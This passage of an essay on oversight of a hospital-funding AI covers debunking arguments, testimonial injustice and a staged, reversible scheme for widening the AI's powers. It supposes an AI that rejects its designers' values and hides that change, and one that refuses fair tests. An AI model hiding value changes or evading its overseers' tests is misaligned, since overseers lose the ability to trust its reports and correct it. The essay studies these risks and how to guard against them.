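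More ambitious arguments target all moral values. They wouldn't help the budget AI, which learned its values from human writing and from training that people designed. If people can't make a reasonable guess about which values are correct, they couldn't have made one when they chose the AI's values. Dale and Saad stress that debunking arguments are extremely controversial, partly because they may discredit too many other beliefs. But an argument that people only half believe can still give them reason to be less sure of their values and to consider moral views they would otherwise have dismissed.

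Dale and Saad worry mainly about what happens when an AI itself acts on such arguments. A system that has learned, perhaps rightly, to reject favouritism towards humans might go on to reject people's special concern for their friends and families. It might also hide the change. Dale and Saad compare such a system to a child in a strict religious home who has doubts but does not explore them until she is free to think for herself.

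Tests show how an AI behaves with the values it has at the time, so the results may no longer apply if those values later change. This is a problem for any plan to hand decisions to AIs that revise their values. The change might be an improvement, but the panel would not know that without testing again. The panel should therefore require the AI to report any change in how it weighs lives. It should also compare the AI's new recommendations with its old ones, in case the AI doesn't report a change.

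### Refusing to believe a machine

The AI might complain that the reviewers doubt it only because it is a machine. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term *testimonial injustice* for cases where prejudice leads people to give a speaker too little credibility. Her main example is Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whom a white jury convicts because it will not take his word over a white woman's. The jury's prejudice wrongs Robinson and also keeps the jury from learning the truth.

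Nobody knows whether people can wrong an AI in this way, but they can miss the truth by refusing to listen to one. A reviewer who dismisses an accurate count of patients because it came from the AI makes the jury's mistake, even if the AI cannot be hurt. The panel can test for this prejudice by showing some reviewers an argument under the AI's name and others the same argument under a doctor's name. If reviewers accept it more often from the doctor, the panel should ask whether the AI's and the doctor's records justify the difference.

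Overseers may well be justified in doubting an AI that says humans cannot judge its values. It is not prejudice to doubt a speaker who has no track record on the question or who gains from being believed. Even a speaker who deserves belief has no automatic right to decide. In *To Kill a Mockingbird*, the jury should have believed Tom Robinson, but it would have been wrong to make him the judge at his own trial.

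### What the panel should do

When the AI says that humans cannot judge its values, the panel should first ask whether its objection concerns access, competence, position or incomprehensibility. The panel should also ask which decisions the AI expects the reviewers to get wrong, how often, and how confident it is that its own answers are right. If the AI says that the reviewers wrongly reject three out of ten good closures, people can examine that claim.

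The panel should then ask for a test and agree with the AI beforehand what each result would mean. They could take 40 old funding decisions whose results are known, hide the results, and have the reviewers and the AI forecast them. This would show who forecasts better and whether each side is as accurate as it thinks. They would have to test the value judgement less directly, for example by checking whether the reviewers change their minds after a month's reflection. If the AI refuses every fair test, the panel should treat this as a warning sign.

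The existing checks should stay in place for now, since the AI's claim is no reason to remove them. To limit the harm from wrong vetoes, the panel can let the AI appeal to a second group of reviewers, who see its argument without knowing how the panel voted. If a decision can't wait for the panel, the AI could act alone in ways the panel can undo, for example by moving staff between hospitals for a week.

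The panel should also get an independent review in which statisticians check the figures, patients say what is missing from them, and an AI system from another developer criticises the argument.

If the AI does well, the panel can widen its powers in steps, each of which leaves a way back.

| What the AI may do | What the panel needs to see first | How the panel can go back |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend, while the panel makes every decision | Nothing beyond the present checks | It has given nothing up |
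| Make small transfers alone, while the panel reviews a random tenth | Honest figures and a year of accurate forecasts | Reverse the transfers |
| Stop a programme from taking new patients for six months | Few bad transfers, and support from independent reviewers | Reopen it, with its staff still in their jobs |
| Close programmes permanently | Strong evidence about its values as well as its forecasts | It may have no way back |

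The panel should decide beforehand which failures would move the AI back a step, because the panel may be reluctant to do this once it relies on the AI. Its reviewers should also decide some cases without the AI's help, to stay in practice and to show whether their error rate is rising.

The panel could keep treating the rare-disease programme's current patients and pay for a small screening service in one region. If screening saves as many people as the AI forecasts, the panel will have better grounds for closing the programme next year. Some people elsewhere may die of cancers that a national service would have found in time, and the panel should count those deaths when it decides how long to wait.
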